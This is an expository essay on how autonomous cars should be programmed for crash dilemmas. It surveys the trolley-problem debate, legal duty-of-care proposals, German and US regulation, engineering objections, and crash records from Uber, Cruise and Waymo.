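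Thornton's Stanford thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), which Gerdes supervised, reports experiments in which an autonomous car drove along an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line under different design choices. She also used an experimental vehicle on a closed course to test software that controls a car's speed at a crosswalk when it is uncertain whether a pedestrian will cross. These tests show that a car can run such software in real time, but they can't establish which weights are right.

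Later researchers have looked more closely at whose interests the car should consider. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) considers a car stuck behind a cyclist at a double yellow line and scores its possible paths by how well they fit the reasons of the people affected. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can minimize risk from any road user's point of view. Cutting in front of a slower car, for example, may be safe for the autonomous car but still frighten the people behind it.

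### Existing law as the answer

Gerdes later took a stricter view of traffic law. Ford has a policy of always following the law, and he and engineers there asked whether it should apply to automated driving. Their answer, by D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, is that existing law already settles whom a car may endanger. Every driver owes other road users a duty of care, meaning an obligation to take reasonable care not to hit them. The proposal has four main parts:

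- The car keeps its duty of care to every road user and may not breach it toward one person to resolve a conflict with another.
- It may break a traffic rule to avoid an imminent collision if it has no lawful way out, predicts greater harm from obeying, and breaches no duty to anyone else.
- Otherwise it obeys every explicit rule, including speed limits that human drivers ignore.
- Where a rule calls for judgment, it may choose a maneuver that keeps traffic moving, as long as the risk is reasonable.

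The second part follows the necessity defense, which excuses someone who breaks a law to prevent a greater harm. Florida's jury instructions require, among other things, that the danger was real and imminent, that the defendant didn't intentionally cause it, and that there was no reasonable alternative. Santoni de Sio (2017), in *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, had also started from this doctrine to ask how cars should behave in unavoidable crashes.

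To put the principles into software, D'Amato and colleagues draw three boundaries around the car. Anything inside the outermost boundary may force the car to brake or turn uncomfortably. The middle boundary marks the smallest distance that satisfies the duty of care, and it changes with speed, weather and the kind of road user. The innermost marks a collision, with a margin for sensor error. When someone crosses the middle boundary, the car may do everything physically possible to avoid hitting that person, but it may not plan a path that brings anybody else inside that boundary.

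Suppose a pedestrian suddenly steps in front of the car on a road with a double yellow line, and braking alone won't prevent a collision. If the opposite lane is empty, the car crosses the line and then returns to its lane. If another car is coming, the autonomous car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian.

Gerdes and Thornton's earlier rules give the opposite result. They rank hitting a pedestrian as worse than hitting a vehicle, so a car following them would swerve into the oncoming vehicle. Gerdes helped write both proposals, and an engineer could implement either. The proposals differ on the moral question of whether a car may endanger an uninvolved person to save someone more vulnerable. This is good evidence for Lin's claim that such software contains ethical choices, even when its designers say they are only following the law.

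Lin would reply to any proposal of this kind that law and ethics can conflict. In the *Atlantic* essay that Smith reposted, he gives the example of speeding in an emergency and warns that a car that slavishly followed the law might be "foolish and dangerous." D'Amato and colleagues answer much of this. They cite a Texas decision that a driver commits no offense by prudently leaving a lane to avoid a fallen branch, which is close to one of Lin's own examples. The ruling applies only in Texas. They also quote a California judge who wrote, in a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, that nobody has to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code." Their own exception covers only imminent collisions, so it wouldn't by itself let a car speed to the emergency room.

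The harder disagreement is about what gives the law moral authority. D'Amato and colleagues treat driving as a social contract in which a driver's only ethical obligations are those the law defines. Lin would be unlikely to accept that, since laws can be silent or unjust. D'Amato and colleagues have a better argument in the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's view that it is wrong to violate one person's rights for a better overall outcome. A driver lawfully in her own lane can fairly object to being hit to save a stranger. But this is a moral argument, and its strength does not depend on the traffic code.

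Suppose that swerving would only scrape an oncoming car, while staying in the lane would kill a pedestrian. The principles still forbid the swerve, because they count any collision as harm, however minor. Gerdes replies that nobody can predict the outcome of a crash well enough to trade one harm for another. That is persuasive when the expected injuries are similar, but much less so when the choice is between a scrape and a death.

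Under the principles, the safety system in Lin's takeover case may brake as hard as it can but may not steer into the bystander. They don't determine whether a car should hit the girl or the grandmother, who are both already in its path. Gerdes said in 2023 that Ford was using the work to develop requirements for its automated vehicles.

### German and US rules

Germany has gone furthest in writing rules about forced choices. In 2017 a government ethics commission prohibited any distinction by personal features, such as age or sex, when an accident is unavoidable. It also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, though it said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. Like D'Amato and colleagues, it held that people who create a risk on the road must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

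The commission's report helped prepare the way for the Autonomous Driving Act of 2021. Under the act, a car's accident-avoidance system must put human life above other interests, and when it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh them by personal features. A company therefore can't sell a car in Germany that chooses between the girl and the grandmother by age, a restriction Lin had expected from the German constitution. An ethics setting that let the owner make that choice would break the same rule. The act doesn't specify whether a car may hit one person to save five. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, therefore refers to its "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

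The US government raised the subject in 2016 and dropped it a year later. In September 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration included ethical considerations among the 15 items it asked carmakers to cover in a voluntary safety assessment. According to Alston & Bird (2017), a law firm, the agency didn't say how it would resolve ethical conflicts and invited comments instead. Few of the comments mentioned ethics, and those that did agreed to leave it for later. The guidance that replaced the policy in September 2017 listed 12 safety elements and left out ethics. *The Reasonable Robot Standard* (Emmons, 2020) argues that the federal government needs to regulate how the software handles ethical decisions.

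International safety tests have mostly left this question out too. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) examines the benchmark scenarios of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which develops international vehicle regulations. These scenarios include another car cutting in and the car ahead slowing down. Everyone on the road benefits when an autonomous car handles such events well, so a car can pass the tests without its maker deciding whom it should put at risk.

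## The objection that crash dilemmas are the wrong problem

Many engineers and lawyers, and some philosophers, think regulators lose little by leaving forced choices out of their rules. Some say that such choices will rarely arise, and that a car should simply brake in its lane when one does. Others say that Lin's cases misdescribe how a car decides, or that nobody programs answers to individual cases into software that learns from data. These objections are independent of one another, since forced choices could be common and still look nothing like a trolley problem.

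### Rare cases and straight-line braking

Bryant Walker Smith had used a version of the trolley problem in early 2012 to warn engineers that a design doesn't always have one right answer. By late 2014, journalists, regulators and academics were asking him "who to kill" more than any other question. In *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (Robohub, 2015), he called the dilemmas "overhyped." Speeding, drinking, texting and tiredness contribute to most crashes, and a car free of these problems should rarely have to choose a victim. For the emergencies that remain, Smith suggested weighting a few general rules, such as slowing down, avoiding humans, avoiding obstacles and staying in the lane. He accepted that this would sometimes fail, because he thought holding out for something better could delay larger gains in safety.

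Brad Templeton, who writes and lectures on robot cars, made a stronger version of the case in *Yikes* (2016). He had never read of a serious crash in which a driver had no escape but could still choose whom to hit, and he guessed that such crashes happen once in "hundreds of billions of miles" of driving. Robot cars should face even fewer, because they have two braking systems, have data on where the crosswalks are, and can take blind corners slowly enough to stop. Templeton also doubted that any company would program its car to leave its right of way and hit someone on a sidewalk. To handle many of the proposed dilemmas, a car would need abilities it doesn't otherwise need, such as counting the people in another vehicle. Building those abilities takes time, and if robot cars are safer than human drivers, delaying them means more deaths.

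Templeton imagines one dilemma for every 1,000 road deaths and robot cars that halve the number of deaths, and concludes that no delay is acceptable. He is right about long delays, but his conclusion is too strong for short ones. If the United States had 30,000 road deaths a year and robot cars would replace all others, a day's delay would lead to about 41 deaths that the cars would have prevented. Better choices in 30 dilemmas a year might save 30 lives each year. They would therefore make up for a day's delay in under a year and a half, but would take more than 40 years to make up for a month's. Lin also asks only that companies explain their choices, which they could do without delaying a launch.

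Davnall has the best argument for braking in a straight line. Braking and steering share the limited grip between the tires and the road. A car that swerves has less grip left for braking, so it hits things at a higher speed, and if braking and steering together need more grip than there is, it skids. Suppose a car is traveling at 50 km/h (31 mph) when somebody steps out eight meters ahead. If it can slow by 8 meters per second every second, it hits that person at about 29 km/h. If steering leaves only 5 of those 8 for braking, the car hits whoever is eight meters away on its new path at about 38 km/h. Davnall cites research that a pedestrian's risk of death at 50 km/h is more than twice the risk at 40 and more than five times the risk at 30. A spin would also endanger the people in the car. At 30 mph, a driver's risk of death is 3 percent in a frontal impact and 25 percent in an impact on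 the driver's side.

Lin had answered this kind of proposal in advance with the examples of a wet road, a tailgater and a distracted driver who can't take over in time. The distracted driver is a good answer to a carmaker that would hand control back in an emergency, but it doesn't apply to Smith, Templeton or Davnall, because the cars they describe brake by themselves.

Rain lengthens the distance a car needs to stop more than the distance it needs to swerve. By a simple calculation that ignores the time needed to turn the wheel and straighten up again, the car above needs 12 meters to stop on a dry road and 10 meters to move two meters sideways. If rain halves the grip, it needs 24 meters to stop but only 14 to move aside. When an obstacle is between 14 and 24 meters ahead, the car can't stop in time but might steer clear. That supports Lin's claim that braking isn't always the best way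 to avoid a crash, but it doesn't show that a car must choose between victims. Davnall's rule is for cases where the car will hit something whichever way it goes.

Davnall concedes more about the tailgater, because her solution covers only crashes involving a single vehicle. In her example, a tarpaulin blows into the road while a large truck is following too closely. Braking hard may do more harm than driving into the tarpaulin. She still leans toward braking, since rear-end collisions are usually mild and the driver behind is at fault, but she admits there is no easy answer. This problem of sharing out risk can come up on any busy road. The designer must decide whether a car may ever protect itself and the people behind it by braking less hard, which puts whatever is ahead at greater risk.

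The simpler rules also require choices of the kind Lin describes, such as how much weight to give "avoid humans" against "stay in the lane." Templeton defends a plan by Mercedes to save the car's own passengers, on the grounds that they are the people the car is most certain to save. In Lin's view, that rule directs a car toward whatever is lightest.

### The deer on the road

Lin's deer case is his best answer to the objection that crash dilemmas are rare, since he cites an estimate that deer cause more than a million car accidents a year in the United States. In this case, an animal appears in front of a car that can't stop in time. The kind of animal matters, both because of its size and because people care about dogs and cats.

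Swerving right may put the car in a ditch or against a tree, which seems a different decision with several children on board than with one adult. Swerving left may lead to a head-on collision, where it matters what kind of vehicle is coming and how many people are in it. Lin adds the state of the tires, whether the occupants are wearing seat belts, any dangerous cargo and the distance to a hospital.

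Lin knew that the sensors of the time couldn't supply much of this information. A car that lacks it faces a large unknown risk, and he says driving into oncoming traffic may then be the worst option. His advice for a car with poor information comes close to Davnall's. But cars could already tell whether the opposite lane was empty, so a programmer could let them move over a little when braking hard would be dangerous.

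The programmer in this example still has to weigh an animal's life against a small risk to people, and a risk to the occupants against a risk to strangers, though nobody has to choose between the girl and the grandmother. Programmers face these decisions even if forced choices are rare.

### Decisions under uncertainty

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, argues that the trolley problem is a poor guide for autonomous cars because it involves a single decision with known outcomes, while a car makes a long series of decisions and is never certain of the result. She expects these cars to use a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for making repeated decisions with incomplete information.

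In a POMDP, the world is always in some state that the car can't fully see. The car keeps a belief, which gives each possible state a probability. It takes an action, receives a reward or pays a cost, gets new sensor readings and updates the belief. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every belief, and the best policy has the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward at the next step, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Roff's example is a tired writer with a paper to finish. A nap gives the greater reward now, but coffee, work and an early night bring more sleep in total.

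To get such a system to behave in a particular way in a dilemma, engineers would have to put it through versions of that dilemma hundreds or perhaps thousands of times. They would also have to specify beforehand which outcome was right, because the mathematics can only optimize for an answer it is given. Philosophers still disagree about which outcome is right in the trolley problem.

Roff quotes Lin's 2017 *Forbes* article "Robot Cars and Fake Ethical Dilemmas," which defends such cases. Lin wrote that a thought experiment "isolates and stress-tests a couple of assumptions," in this case about whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. In the 2016 chapter he compares this to sending spiders into space to find out how microgravity affects their webs, an experiment it would be silly to reject because no spiders live there.

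This answers the complaint that the cases are far-fetched, but it is less convincing about uncertainty, because a principle that seems clear when deaths are certain may give little guidance about small risks. Davnall borrows an example from the legal scholar Barbara Fried, in which a city is deciding whether to build a sports stadium. Large building projects sometimes kill workers, but the city is deciding how much to spend on safety, not whether to trade a life for entertainment. A consequentialist can multiply each death by its probability. Someone who thinks killing is worse than letting die still has to say how bad it is to impose a one-in-a-million risk of killing, and the trolley problem doesn't help with that.

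But uncertainty doesn't make thought experiments useless. Basl and Behrends, who are critics themselves, reject this objection in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*. A philosopher can easily describe a switch with an 80 percent chance of diverting the trolley, and Lin's school-bus case already uses odds.

Roff also accepts that engineers must decide how a car will trade off conflicting objectives, which they do by setting the rewards in the formula. An engineer who makes the penalty for hitting a cyclist ten times the penalty for hitting a car has made the kind of choice Lin discusses, even if it takes effect through thousands of small steering movements. Much of Roff's disagreement with Lin is therefore about priorities. She would rather discuss whether poor neighborhoods far from a supermarket will benefit from autonomous cars, or whether cities will fence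 pedestrians off the streets to make room for the cars.

### Behavior learned from data

Basl and Behrends think the best objection comes from machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from examples. They compare it to training a dog. Nobody can wire a dog's brain to respond to "sit," so the trainer rewards the dog for sitting until it sits on command. Similarly, an engineer can't insert the right answer to one dilemma. She has to change the training data, and that may change how the car drives in every other situation.

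They imagine two programmers. One wants to include many unavoidable crashes in the training data because it is so important that the car does the right thing in them. The other replies that such crashes are very rare, and that training for them could make the car worse at ordinary driving or even cause more crashes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet kills 1,000 people a year in ordinary driving and faces ten dilemmas a year, in each of which a better choice would save four lives. Training for the dilemmas would save at most 40 people a year, but if it made ordinary driving 5 percent more deadly, it would kill 50 more. Someone who believes in saving the greatest number should therefore leave the dilemmas out and accept a car that may occasionally hit five people to avoid one.

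This is a strong argument against programming a car to follow the verdict on a trolley problem. Basl and Behrends attribute the view that cars should be programmed this way to several writers, and cite Lin's 2013 *Atlantic* essay as an example. The argument doesn't apply well to Lin's later chapter, because he uses his cases there to show that programmers face a choice, and he leaves most of the cases undecided.

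The argument is a stronger objection to Lin's claim that programmers have a year or more to think. Even a careful engineer may be unable to predict what a network she trains will do at a particular intersection. She is responsible more for what she chose to train it on, and Basl and Behrends call those choices ethical too. Lin took a similar position when he told Spangler that carmakers make ethical judgments in deciding what a car will detect and predict.

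How widely the objection applies depends on how much of the driving is machine-learned. Basl and Behrends say that machine learning is central to at least the systems that detect objects. Lin's claim that engineers decide in advance still holds where they write the limits on steering and braking by hand, as Gerdes and Thornton did in their research.

### How the group's work widened

Lin came to share part of the critics' worry. He still thought the trolley problem was a good way to introduce engineers to ethics, but he said its fame and whimsical tone "can shield you from considering a wider range of dilemmas," according to a press report excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Modern variations on the 'Trolley Problem' meme*.

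Jenkins had already taken up some of the wider questions in *Autonomous Vehicles Ethics & Law* (2016), a policy paper for the think tank New America. He asks what a car must be able to tell apart before it may use public roads, and whether being safer than a human driver is enough. He also asks about people who die in crashes with autonomous cars but would have lived if humans had been driving. There will be some such people even if autonomous cars halve the number of deaths.

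*Autonomous Vehicle Ethics*, the 2022 book that Jenkins edited with David Černý and Tomáš Hříbek, continued in this direction. In their *Call for Contributors* (2018), the editors invited economists, sociologists and urban planners as well as philosophers to write on questions "beyond the trolley problem." The Karel Čapek Center's program for the June 2019 Prague workshop, also titled *Autonomous Vehicle Ethics*, lists a talk by Lin on algorithmic bias. Oxford University Press published the book with 26 new chapters. In its description of the book, the publisher says very few philosophers now accept the trolley problem as a perfect analogy for driverless cars.

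The group's largest attempt to move beyond invented cases was a project with the University of Massachusetts Lowell and Manhattan College that ran from July 2017 to June 2020. Bolkan reported in *Researchers Land Nearly $600,000 to Study Ethics of Self-Driving Cars* that the US National Science Foundation gave the three institutions $556,000. According to the abstract in CPS-VO's *Standard Grant*, the team planned to turn ethical theories into algorithms and then model how often crashes would happen, and how severe the injuries would be, with different shares of autonomous cars on the road.

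Robinson, Sun and eight colleagues, including Jenkins, carried out part of this plan in *Modelling Ethical Algorithms in Autonomous Vehicles Using Crash Data* (2022). They used crash data to model three scenarios in which an autonomous car is exposed to risk. For each, they worked out what the car could do and what it should do according to ethical views that differ on how far one may favor oneself over others.

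Robinson and colleagues found that a car may have options a human driver lacks, so copying the most ethical human driver wouldn't always be right. They also argue that better information about the consequences can reduce disagreement. If one maneuver leaves everyone with only bruises, someone who puts passengers first and someone who counts everybody equally can both choose it. This partly answers Roff, because their method uses real risks instead of the certain deaths in the trolley problem. But they offer it as a proof of principle, and three scenarios can't show how often ethical theories would disagree on the road.

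The same grant paid for a sharp attack on the attention given to dilemmas. Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, criticize a website that asks visitors whom a car should kill. They argue, without giving a count, that very few accidents resemble the trolley problem, and that cars that got every such case wrong would still save far more lives than they took. But they also use a case much like Lin's two motorcyclists, with seat belts in place of helmets, to show that saving the most lives isn't always right, so they rely on the kind of case they think gets too much attention.

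### The record of deployed cars

Templeton called for research on how often forced choices occur, and the crash records of driverless cars are an obvious source. By the end of September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver, and the company calculated that they had about 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same areas.

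That is good evidence about overall safety, but very weak evidence about events as rare as the ones Templeton has in mind. If an event never happens in n miles, its rate could still be as high as about 3 in n, at 95 percent confidence. So even if none of those 127 million miles included a forced choice, the rate could be as high as one in 42 million miles. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, which would mean some 70,000 forced choices annually. The record would be compatible with that figure and also with Templeton's guess, which implies fewer than 30. Even for ordinary crashes, *AI vs. Human Drivers* (Schneier 2025) quotes a warning that it may never be possible to establish the safety of these cars with certainty.

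Individual crashes reveal more about the decisions that matter. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to reduce false alarms. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

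In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and the child had minor injuries. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough near a school when children were arriving.

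None of these three cars had to choose between victims, but each crash involved a decision about risk that somebody had made beforehand. Uber's delay protected passengers and the people behind them from needless braking, but increased the danger to anyone who really was in the road. Cruise's car was clearing the lane for other traffic. Driving more slowly past a school delays passengers a little but makes children much safer. These crashes support both the critics' view that trolley problems draw attention away from more common problems and Lin's view that programmers decide whom to put at risk.

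Such decisions are hard to see in crash records when nothing goes wrong. Suppose a car is passing a cyclist on its right while traffic approaches on its left. In this example, with invented numbers, keeping well away from the cyclist carries a 1 in 100 million risk of hitting her and a 3 in 100 million risk of hitting an oncoming car. Moving a foot closer to her changes those risks to 2 in 100 million and 1 in 100 million. Over a billion such passes, the closer position means 20 fewer collisions with cars and 10 more with cyclists. The total falls, but cyclists are worse off, and no single pass would look like a dilemma to an observer.

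A regulator trying to detect that pattern would need to know where cars position themselves, whom they hit, and how often they nearly hit someone. Companies hold most of that information. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) call crash and near-crash records crucial to improving autonomous vehicle design, and study what keeps companies from sharing them.
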